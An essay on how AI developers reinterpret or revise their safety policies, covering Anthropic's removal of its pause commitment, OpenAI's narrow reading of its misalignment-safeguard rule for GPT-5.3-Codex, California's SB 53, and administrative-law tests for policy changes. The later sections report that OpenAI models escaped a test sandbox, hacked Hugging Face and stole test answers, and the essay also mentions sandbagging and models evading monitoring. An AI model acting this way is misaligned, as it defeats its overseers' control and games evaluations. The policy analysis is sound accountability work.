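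When Anthropic dropped the promise, the overtaking it feared had "not yet arisen", as the company conceded in the policy. Its decision therefore rested on a guess, as the drafters' had, though with two and a half more years of experience. This complicates the usual contrast between present evidence and the drafters' guesses, which people tend to draw when they argue for judging old provisions afresh.

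Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so it could have kept the sentence about pausing unchanged and defined those levels in ways that made compliance easy. The company rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit of the RSP", and rewrote the policy openly.

A company that gave the drafters' intent no authority would have had no such reason to refuse. Anthropic's choice fits the narrower position that successors may replace an old provision on its merits but should not strip it of substance while it remains in force. Defenders of fidelity also want changes made by open amendment, so they have little reason to object to the procedure, though they can still object that Anthropic amended too readily.

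GovAI thought the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but then it would have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred an honest statement of what the company would do. It also accepted that a real pause would have been a credible warning, and more likely than a worrying Risk Report to lead others to act.

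### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He saw the original RSP as a first version, thought most first versions were pretty bad, and was frustrated that people treated this one as a "sacred cow". If he had known how hard it would be to revise, he would have argued for a far less ambitious design. He also conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was deliberately binding its future decisions, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

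Karnofsky argues that a commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if its author anticipates the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if not. For example, Anthropic responded to the security requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy by working hard to limit how much data could leave its systems, so that nobody could easily copy a model's weights. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable bet, but he worried that it had drawn attention away from many duller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

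Karnofsky thought the policy worked better on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Blocking them reliably was hard but achievable. It required cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, and he believed Anthropic would not have managed it without something like the RSP. He compared setting such a goal to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his personal record than by trying to set a world record. The requirements at the highest levels were like the world record, and staff who faced them either considered long shots or made gradual improvements and hoped the deadline was far away.

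Karnofsky also argued that attaching a severe consequence to a finding distorts the judgment of the people who make it. Staff knew that if they declared a model past one of the highest thresholds, the RSP would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he did not want its assessors to work under that pressure.

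A small calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose that assessors put the probability that a model has crossed a threshold at $p$. A false alarm costs $C$, and a missed crossing costs $D$. The expected cost of staying silent is $pD$, and the expected cost of declaring a crossing is $(1-p)C$, so they should declare one when

$$p>\frac{C}{C+D}.$$

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, assessors will declare a crossing once they think it more likely than not. If a compulsory pause makes a false alarm nine times as bad as a miss, they will wait until they are more than 90% sure, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

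Version 3.0 reduces $C$, since Anthropic can now report a high risk without having to pause. Another remedy would keep the required pause but let someone outside the company decide whether the risk is high. A false alarm mostly hurts the company, while a miss mostly hurts the public, so assessors who work for the company are likely to demand too much evidence even under a mild rule. Independent assessors would not have that bias. Karnofsky was wary of requiring outside review early because hardly anyone had experience with it, and because Anthropic could not easily rebut an unreasonable reviewer without revealing confidential information. These worries are fair, and Anthropic had begun pilot reviews, but the worries are a better reason to train reviewers quickly than to remove the rule those reviewers would apply.

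### Should it matter that a change loosens a rule?

Karnofsky wanted people to judge each change on its merits. He argued that relaxing a commitment should not in itself count against a company, because it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. He did want some friction, though less than he had encountered. He also disputed that Anthropic could revise the RSP whenever it liked, since this revision had taken about a year of effort.

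Karnofsky saw the revision mainly as a way to correct faults in the design, and he did not claim that some recent event had forced it. He did not think the risk from current models was high, and he had expected for some time that governments would do too little. His view goes further than Lessig's translation, which requires an interpreter to identify an assumption that has since failed. On Karnofsky's view, successors may also conclude that the provision was a mistake from the start.

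Ignoring whether a change relaxes or tightens a rule is a mistake because commercial pressure mostly favors relaxing. A company gains more from wrongly relaxing a costly rule than from wrongly tightening it, so it will probably make the first mistake more often. An outsider who knows only that a company has relaxed such a rule has some reason for suspicion, much as a bank looks harder at a loan that an employee has approved for himself. Good arguments can overcome that suspicion, but outsiders see less of the evidence than the company does and need some way to decide how closely to examine a change.

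The timing of this revision adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic dropped the promise before anyone found out whether it would keep it. Its leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the highest thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirements by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He wanted to act early because he feared that if Anthropic dropped the promise at the last moment, rivals would learn that such commitments last only until they become inconvenient.

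Karnofsky conceded that flexibility to do the right thing is also flexibility to do nothing. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps but can't ensure that they are good, and the same would be true at any company that copied it. He hoped that observers would compare companies' documents, so that a good report from Anthropic would embarrass a rival with a poor one. How much pressure this creates depends, as he said, on how worried people are about AI. It also depends on employees who care about safety. A company without them could publish something perfunctory and point out that its policy resembles Anthropic's. Karnofsky's answer is that such a company would abandon a strict promise as soon as keeping it hurt the company. He may be right, but it would have to abandon that promise in public, which it could avoid if it had promised only to publish a report.

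### What "living document" led readers to expect

Anthropic said it had always planned the RSP as a living document. Critics replied that readers had expected the company to adjust the safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments, which many people regarded as the core of the policy and had relied on in their own plans. Karnofsky answered that some of his other projects had become almost unrecognisable. He said he would never have agreed that a completely new kind of policy would change only in its details.

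Readers of a "living document" know that it will change, but not how much. The earlier amendments support the critics. Version 2.0 relaxed several requirements in October 2024. Models able to copy themselves and survive without human help would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, and Anthropic would run its full evaluations up to six months apart instead of three. Yet in the changelog Anthropic described these changes as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A careful reader would have concluded that Anthropic might change the details but would keep the commitment.

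The escape clause is some evidence on the other side, because it made the promise conditional from the beginning, and GovAI worried less about the revision for that reason. But an escape clause describes when a promise does not apply. Readers who accepted that Anthropic might proceed if a reckless rival overtook it had not accepted that Anthropic might delete the promise before that happened.

Strauss's living constitution doesn't help Anthropic much either. It changes one case at a time, and judges have to explain each departure from precedent. Version 3.0 was closer to Jefferson's idea, in which the old law ends and the living are free to write a new one. Anthropic's amendment procedure allowed this, and the company explained its reasons at length. Someone can accept those reasons and still think the company should answer for the change. Mowshowitz's commentary on the revision, *Anthropic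 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, includes the argument that abandoning the old policy was right but that people who break promises should be held accountable.

### Amodei's defence and the use of discretion

The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised Anthropic's conduct over the past year. His complaints, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included the loss of the unilateral commitments in version 3.0 and the separate compliance framework Anthropic had written for its legal duties, which Calvin considered weaker than the RSP. By Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 21 October that the company could have handled some of the other matters better, but he defended both of these decisions as necessary for flexibility.

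Most of Amodei's reply was about Anthropic's record. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that had hurt the company commercially but made AI safer. One was to hold back its Mythos models. Anthropic first had them in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then it let only a small group of partners use them, for work on cyber defence. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

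The Mythos delay is good evidence that people with discretion can respond to dangers that a policy does not cover. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, and earlier versions listed them only as something to assess. Successors who did no more than the thresholds required could have released the models months earlier. But the old RSP also left Anthropic free to be more careful than its rules required, and the delay shows the value of that freedom. Defending the 2026 revision, which gave the company more freedom to be less careful, requires a different kind of example.

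At the end of November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It did this on its own, though nine months earlier it had argued that it could not bind itself to unilateral restraint. Karnofsky had thought that a unilateral pause might one day be right and objected only to promising one in advance. A critic could answer that the promise would have done less harm than Anthropic feared. But the pause differs from what Anthropic declined to promise, because a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally.

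Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude followed once AI began to improve itself, the waiting periods would total 84 days. Anthropic called the measure a first small step and an experiment, so it can lengthen the period or end it.

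In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Unless the escape clause applied, the first two versions of the RSP would have required a pause if adequate safeguards were lacking, even if the chief executive remained confident that the problem could be solved.

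## The case for holding developers to what they told the public

Anthropic and its critics disagreed about how much change the phrase "living document" allowed. Some people think that a published commitment means what the developer led its audience to believe, so neither Anthropic's private understanding of the phrase nor the quality of version 3.0 can settle the disagreement.

The English philosopher William Paley gave the classic argument for this view in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). He used the example of Temures, better known as Tamerlane, who promised a besieged garrison that he would shed no blood if it surrendered. The soldiers surrendered and he buried them alive, which kept the promise in the sense he privately intended. Paley concluded that a promise binds in the sense in which the promiser believed the other party accepted it. By that standard Temures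 broke his promise, because he knew what the garrison thought he was offering. Paley rejected the promiser's private meaning as the standard because it would let him raise expectations he never meant to satisfy. He also rejected whatever meaning the other party happened to give the promise, since the promiser might then owe things he had never agreed to.

Paley's rule is harder to apply to a company. Several people write a safety policy, and they may disagree about how readers will take a sentence, or may never have considered the question. A careless company would also do better under the rule than an attentive one, because it would not have noticed the impression it was giving. For a published document, it makes more sense to ask what a reasonable outside reader would have understood. Courts mostly interpret contracts this way, and when a standard form is still ambiguous, they often choose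 the meaning less favorable to the party that wrote it.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained why the audience's understanding matters. Suppose Ann knows that Ben wants to be sure she will do something. She sets out to assure him and succeeds, and both of them know all this. Scanlon argues that Ann must then do it unless Ben releases her or she has some special justification. Warning Ben or offering him compensation is not enough, because he wanted assurance that she would do it.

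Scanlon also described weaker duties that apply when nobody has promised anything. People should take care not to create false expectations if others would suffer a loss by relying on them. Someone who has created such an expectation must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough.

The case for holding developers to their public statements depends largely on whether a safety policy assures its readers of something or only describes a plan. Words such as "commit" and "require" suggest assurance, while "living document" suggests a plan. Unlike a promise to one person, a promise to the public leaves no single person who can release the company from it. The most a developer can do is give notice before it changes course.

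### OpenAI's "intended meaning"

In February 2026, OpenAI had to decide what its own framework required of GPT-5.3-Codex, a new programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the decision. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model. It had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but it could not rule this out and chose to be cautious. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attack scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

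In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the requirements for a High rating in cybersecurity include safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's wishes, "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's staff were using GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company monitored that use only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

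OpenAI addressed the gap in a short note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High model needed these safeguards before internal deployment. Its "intended meaning" was that a High model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, so on its reading the safeguards were not compulsory.

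### What the text supports

The framework sets out its rules in a table with columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, is in the risk column, as part of an explanation that an autonomous model able to get past sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other danger. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. Other parts of the document also bear on the dispute.

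| Part of the framework | For requiring the safeguards | For OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards column, High cybersecurity | The only condition is large-scale internal deployment | The heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so they may apply only where the risk exists |
| Risk column, High cybersecurity | Explains the rule without limiting it | Connects loss of control to long-range autonomy |
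| Entry on long-range autonomy in a separate table of "research categories" | A model that is High in any tracked category needs a misalignment safeguards report | The entry describes a response to models that have long-range autonomy |
| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | Lack of autonomy is one way to meet the standard | The drafters saw less danger in a model that cannot act alone |

Judging by the entries around it, the entry on long-range autonomy probably covers only autonomous models, so it is weaker evidence against OpenAI than it looks on its own. The sandbagging entry, for example, gives staff instructions for testing a model that underperforms on purpose, which make sense only for models that do so.

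But if that entry already requires a misalignment report for any model that is both High and autonomous, the separate line under cybersecurity adds little on OpenAI's reading. The line has a clear purpose on the stricter reading, since a model skilled at hacking is the kind most likely to break out of its own restrictions. OpenAI put no such line under biology or AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, named cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards. The reviewer also complained that the framework said so little about how well safeguards had to work that it "isn't much of a commitment".

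The appendix is the best evidence for the stricter reading. It lists several claims a developer can establish to show that it has dealt with misalignment, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. If models without autonomy were exempt from the start, there would be little reason to list lack of autonomy as a way of complying.

### Who had to prove what

The two readings differ most in what OpenAI had to prove before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex internally without new safeguards. The stricter reading required OpenAI to establish that the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI's own reading required only that there be no evidence of autonomy. The appendix suggests using evaluations of long-range autonomy to establish this. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations of that kind and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks through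 a computer's command line.

OpenAI treated uncertainty in opposite ways within one document. It applied the High safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out High capability, but it didn't apply the misalignment safeguards even though it couldn't reliably measure autonomy.

The evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex itself was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular gave it a set of multi-stage attacks, it completed none. OpenAI may well have been right that the model could not run a serious attack alone, but a public commitment to establish this before large-scale use would have required more than a plausible guess.

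In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules and therefore California law. The group argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote of the rules, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me." He thought OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time, and was now blaming the wording.

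OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment.

Paley's view, taken literally, could help OpenAI somewhat. If the company really had not noticed how readers would understand its words, it had not believed that they were accepting the stricter promise. But the weakness of judging a published policy by its authors' beliefs is that it makes their inattention an excuse. OpenAI conceded that its wording could suggest the stricter promise, and most of the text supports that reading. A reasonable reader in 2025 would have expected the safeguards, or at least a documented demonstration that this model didn't need them.

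OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the release, since the people who approve amendments were already reviewing the model.

### How an appeal to intent loosened the rule

People who want to bind successors to the drafters' purposes usually expect this to keep the rules strict, but here OpenAI appealed to the drafters' intent to explain why a safeguard did not apply. The intent may have been genuine, since the risk column shows that somebody had autonomy in mind. But only OpenAI could attest to what it had meant, and it gave its account at a time when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient.

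The other recent clarification also favoured the developer. When Anthropic explained in April 2026 what it had meant by compressing two years of AI progress into one, it chose the interpretation that a model would take longer to reach. Two examples don't establish a pattern, and Anthropic changed its text within weeks. Still, a company that is allowed to choose between two meanings after publication has an obvious reason to remember intending the less demanding one.

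Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of one safeguard, the monitoring OpenAI introduced that summer, at about 20%.

OpenAI introduced the monitoring after two of its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that month that the models had found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then stole the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, recalled OpenAI's defence from February and asked "where are the safeguards now", given that these models plainly had long-range autonomy.

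This shows that the clause addressed a realistic danger. The framework warned of models that could bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", and five months after OpenAI adopted the narrower reading, its models escaped from a sandbox. Those models were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their escape doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. By the time they escaped, even the narrower reading would have required the safeguards.

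In February OpenAI had promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. In August, while rewriting the framework, it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. But when it rated Astra in September, it still referred readers to the 2025 framework, with the disputed sentence unchanged. OpenAI's practice changed faster than its text, and by November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour as part of internal deployment.

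Public meaning doesn't settle every dispute. After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston thought that on a plain reading the models had also reached the Critical threshold, but he accepted that the wording left room for argument. A Critical model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have used the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A developer that wants to avoid reasonable disagreement over such a phrase has to write more precisely.

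### What changes when the law enforces a safety policy

Until 2026 a company that misread its own policy risked little more than criticism. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

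Johnston thought this set a very low bar, since a company may choose its own plan and change it when it needs to, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. So he found the alleged violation "especially embarrassing".

Even a low bar changes who decides what the words mean. When a policy is purely voluntary, a Responsible Scaling Officer or a Safety Advisory Group can adopt a reading and nobody outside the company can overrule it. SB 53 lets the attorney general ask a court to impose a different one. The company can tell the court what it intended, but the judge doesn't have to accept that as the meaning of the text. The law excuses a misleading statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but far-fetched reading would not qualify. Quietly reinterpreting a policy also becomes riskier, because a court might find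 that the new reading was a material change that the company should have published and justified.

This power has limits. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Developers also write the documents that the law enforces. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's framework under the California law. It divides cybersecurity capability into three tiers, the second of which closely matches the High level in the Preparedness Framework. But it lists no required safeguards for the tiers, and OpenAI promises only to tailor its measures so that risks stay "acceptable". It also has no counterpart to the sentence that caused the February dispute. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that it had at most broken a voluntary policy, though the ban on misleading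 statements might still apply to what it said about that policy.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that in August OpenAI asked California for a stricter law requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Such a requirement would also protect people inside the company, because they would no longer have to win an argument about the framework's intended meaning before switching the monitors on.

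The attorney general's office would not say in February whether it was investigating the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. It acted publicly only after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarised his allegation that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

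The state presented this as a case about cybersecurity incidents, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI read its framework correctly in February. But if the claim that OpenAI misled the public goes to trial, the court will have to consider what the company's statements led people to believe.

### Who relied on Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic openly deleted its promise to pause rather than reinterpreting it, so the dispute is about what people had believed before the deletion and what they had done because of those beliefs. Much of the evidence comes from private conversations.

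Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in the AI safety community, gave the most detailed account. He said Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to a mast, the same image of Ulysses that philosophers use for precommitment. He had gone to them earlier because he thought Anthropic had broken a promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. Employees denied that there had been such a promise, but said the RSP was an explicit commitment that he should hold them to. Others told him that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it.

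Mowshowitz reproduced a similar story from Ruben Bloom. In 2022, Anthropic employees gave Bloom the company's commitment not to push the frontier as a reason to worry less. Later the RSP became the reason, and now, Bloom said, "that too has caved". Mowshowitz had also believed that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier. He wrote that people had based major life decisions on that belief, including how far to support the company, and that he saw no sign of anyone at Anthropic correcting it. He thought many people who worried about AI had accepted the RSP as a compromise, in which companies could carry on for now because they had agreed to stop under stated conditions.

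Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought Anthropic had gained from the commitments because the company and its staff had used them to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, expected that staff had sometimes dismissed critics in this way. He also accepted that the RSP had helped somewhat with recruitment, though less than the talk of staying behind the frontier. He disagreed about regulation, because the company had meant its voluntary rules to become a model for law.

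Thomas's most important admission was that much of the text of the first RSP, along with many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those responsible. He also said that no version had made clear what a "commitment" was supposed to be. His account is better evidence than a critic's recollection, because he is an insider who thinks the new policy is an improvement and had no reason to exaggerate. It is also the right kind of evidence under Paley's rule, since it comes from the people who made the promise. Evan Hubinger, another employee, had publicly insisted in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were very clear.

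Karnofsky replied that he guessed there was some truth in the claims, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He couldn't recall encountering such promises firsthand. Critics such as Habryka agree that Karnofsky himself had been consistent about the RSP's limits.

He is partly right. Habryka was specific about what employees had told him, but neither he nor Bloom named a job taken or a campaign dropped because of the RSP. The kind of reliance Mowshowitz described would be hard to document anyway, because it mostly consists of things people didn't do, and someone who decided in 2024 not to campaign against Anthropic left no record of that decision.

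Scanlon, though, holds that a promise can bind even if nobody has suffered a loss. If Anthropic set out to assure people that it would pause, and knew that they wanted this assurance, it owed them the pause or a special justification for not pausing. Karnofsky's point counts mainly against the weaker duty to protect people from losses, and also against the economists' argument for rules, which depends on people having acted differently because of the policy.

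Not everyone believed the assurance. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that he would feel betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in the RSP. A company that makes a public promise can't owe each reader something different depending on how trusting they were, which is another reason to ask how a reasonable reader would have understood it. In Anthropic's case, such a reader would have noticed the escape clause and the company's right to amend the policy, but would also have read the word "commitment" repeatedly and heard employees take it literally.

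The timing is awkward for Anthropic even under the weaker duty. Thomas said that many staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, more than a year before the company adopted it. In the meantime, Anthropic published two revisions of the old policy, and both kept the promise to pause. The company didn't have to announce every internal proposal, but anyone who joined it or defended it in public during that time because of the promise did so without knowing that people inside were working to remove it.

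### When breaking a promise is the right choice

Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon the promise. He called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" given what the company was trying to do, and said Anthropic should never have published it. He wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, but not because of an old document, since he thought that would look like self-sabotage. He still held that people who break promises should answer for it. Mowshowitz agreed that a good reason for breaking a promise does not remove the consequences, and observed that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to keep the promise purely because it had made it.

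This position is familiar from private life, though it can sound inconsistent. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take a stranger to hospital has done the right thing and still owes the friend an apology. Philosophers call the leftover obligation a moral remainder. Thomas seems to have felt one, since he described "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the first version even though he preferred the new policy.

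It is harder to say what the penalty should be when a company withdraws an assurance. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic should lose the use of the word "committed". He objected when its staff went on applying it to the new policy, and thought "intending" was now the accurate term. This is a modest penalty, but it follows from Scanlon's account, since a company that has shown it will withdraw an assurance can't give the same assurance again with the same words. Mowshowitz also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The halt in general releases that began in November may test that promise.

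The penalty for breaking a promise should depend on how the company broke it. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change early, and thought that silently breaking the old policy later, or rewriting it just before a release, would have been worse. If critics punish an open amendment as severely as a hidden violation, the next company will prefer to hide its violation. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that people were already angrier with Anthropic for breaking safety promises than with OpenAI, which in this reader's opinion had never taken safety seriously.

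Strict accountability may also lead developers to promise less. A lawyer who has followed the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would advise a company to write that it "may consider" safeguards rather than "require" them. But a company that writes this way gives up much of the goodwill that a firm promise could have earned.

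## The case for a presumption that successors can rebut

Developers will make few firm promises if they can never withdraw one, and outsiders will put little faith in promises that a company can withdraw whenever it likes. One compromise is to presume that the drafters' purpose still governs, but to let successors rebut the presumption. Successors first work out what the purpose requires today, by something like Lessig's translation. If they want to do less than that, they have to meet a stated burden. Otherwise, the old provision stands.

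Under a rebuttable presumption, a company that wants to relax a commitment has to justify the change, and the old commitment stands if the arguments on each side are equally strong. Amending the commitment openly mostly satisfies defenders of strict fidelity, but it isn't enough here, because a company can announce an amendment and still fail to justify it. The presumption also makes loosening a commitment harder than tightening one, whereas Karnofsky wanted the two to start level.

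The burden of rebuttal needs a definite standard, or successors will meet it just by observing that times have changed. American courts have spent decades working out what a government agency must do when it abandons a rule that its earlier leaders adopted, often under a president of the other party.

### How government agencies change course

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered car makers to begin fitting new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The department's road safety agency estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, assuming that 60% of new cars would have airbags. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. The agency, now under a new administration, rescinded the rule after concluding that it would cost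 about $1 billion and might save hardly anyone.

Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily. If detachable belts didn't work, the obvious response was to require airbags instead, which the agency still considered effective. Yet the agency had never discussed that option. In court, the car makers raised objections to it, such as the difficulty of installing airbags in small cars. The justices refused to consider these objections because the agency had not given them as its reasons.

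The Court accepted that an agency may revoke a rule because of serious doubts about whether the rule works. But the agency can't just cite "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has and, usually, why it didn't look for more before acting. The Court also presumed that keeping to "the settled rule" is the best way for an agency to carry out the policies Congress gave it.

Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the majority about the airbags but not about the belts, and three other justices joined his partial dissent (Pierce, 2026). He thought a change of administration could itself be a good reason to reappraise a rule. *Restoring Reason* (McKarcher, 2008) points out that the majority did not adopt that position. Even if it is right for governments, it doesn't transfer to AI companies, because voters choose an administration partly to change policy, while the people a safety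 policy protects have no vote on who runs the company.

The presumption in favour of the settled rule turned out to be weak. For years the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, tolerated a single passing swearword. It reversed this policy in 2004, after the singer Bono swore once during the Golden Globe Awards. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), Antonin Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that a change of policy doesn't always need a stronger justification than a new policy would. An agency has to show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not persuade a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one.

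Scalia required a fuller explanation in some cases, such as when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. The commission met his standard because it had openly declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law" and imposed no penalties on broadcasters for programmes that aired before the change.

The Department of Labor failed the same test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016). The case was about whether the law entitled service advisors, who sell repairs at car dealerships, to overtime pay. The department said in 1970 that it did, treated them as exempt from 1978, and returned to its first reading in 2011. By then dealers had based service advisors' pay on the exemption for more than thirty years. The department acknowledged this but said little more than that its new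 reading was reasonable, so the Court gave that reading no weight.

The department still had to explain its return to the reading it first adopted, because people had come to rely on a later one. Similarly, if a company openly follows a revised reading of its safety policy for years and others plan around it, successors who return to the drafters' purpose will owe an explanation. This hardly matters yet, since the oldest of these policies is three years old.

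### A test for safety policies

When an agency changes a policy, a court can ask whether the agency's statute permits the new one. A company writes the whole of its voluntary policy, so successors have no higher text to follow, and the drafters' purpose has to take the statute's place. Successors should explain either how a change serves that purpose or why they now reject it.

The *Fox* standard is also too lenient for a company. Scalia treated an agency's deliberate change of policy as enough evidence that it believed the new policy was better. When a company is about to launch a model, a deliberate change may show only that the old rule was expensive. The table adapts the legal requirements to account for this.

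| What successors must do | Legal model | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the change when they make it | *Fox* | Keeping the words and quietly applying them differently |
| Connect their reasons to the drafters' purpose | *State Farm*, with purpose in place of the statute | Saying only that the new rule is more practical |
| Consider the nearest alternative that keeps the protection | *State Farm* | Dropping a safeguard because one version of it works badly |
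| State which of the drafters' factual beliefs were wrong, with evidence | *Fox* | Citing "what we have learned" without saying what it was |
| Say who relied on the old provision and how the change treats them | *Encino* | Mentioning that people relied on it and moving on |

A company has to give its reasons when it makes the change. An explanation it gives only after critics complain is no better than the one the car makers offered in court.

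OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and one of the changes shows how the test works. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new version because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular task. Testing a model fine-tuned for something dangerous helps to show what a skilled attacker could get out of it. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that the company had updated the framework.

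The change wasn't secret, since OpenAI published the new text. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the framework's Appendix A as a list of changes because it was incomplete. If the appendix left out the change to fine-tuning, as Adler's word "quietly" suggests, OpenAI barely announced it, because readers could find it only by comparing two long documents.

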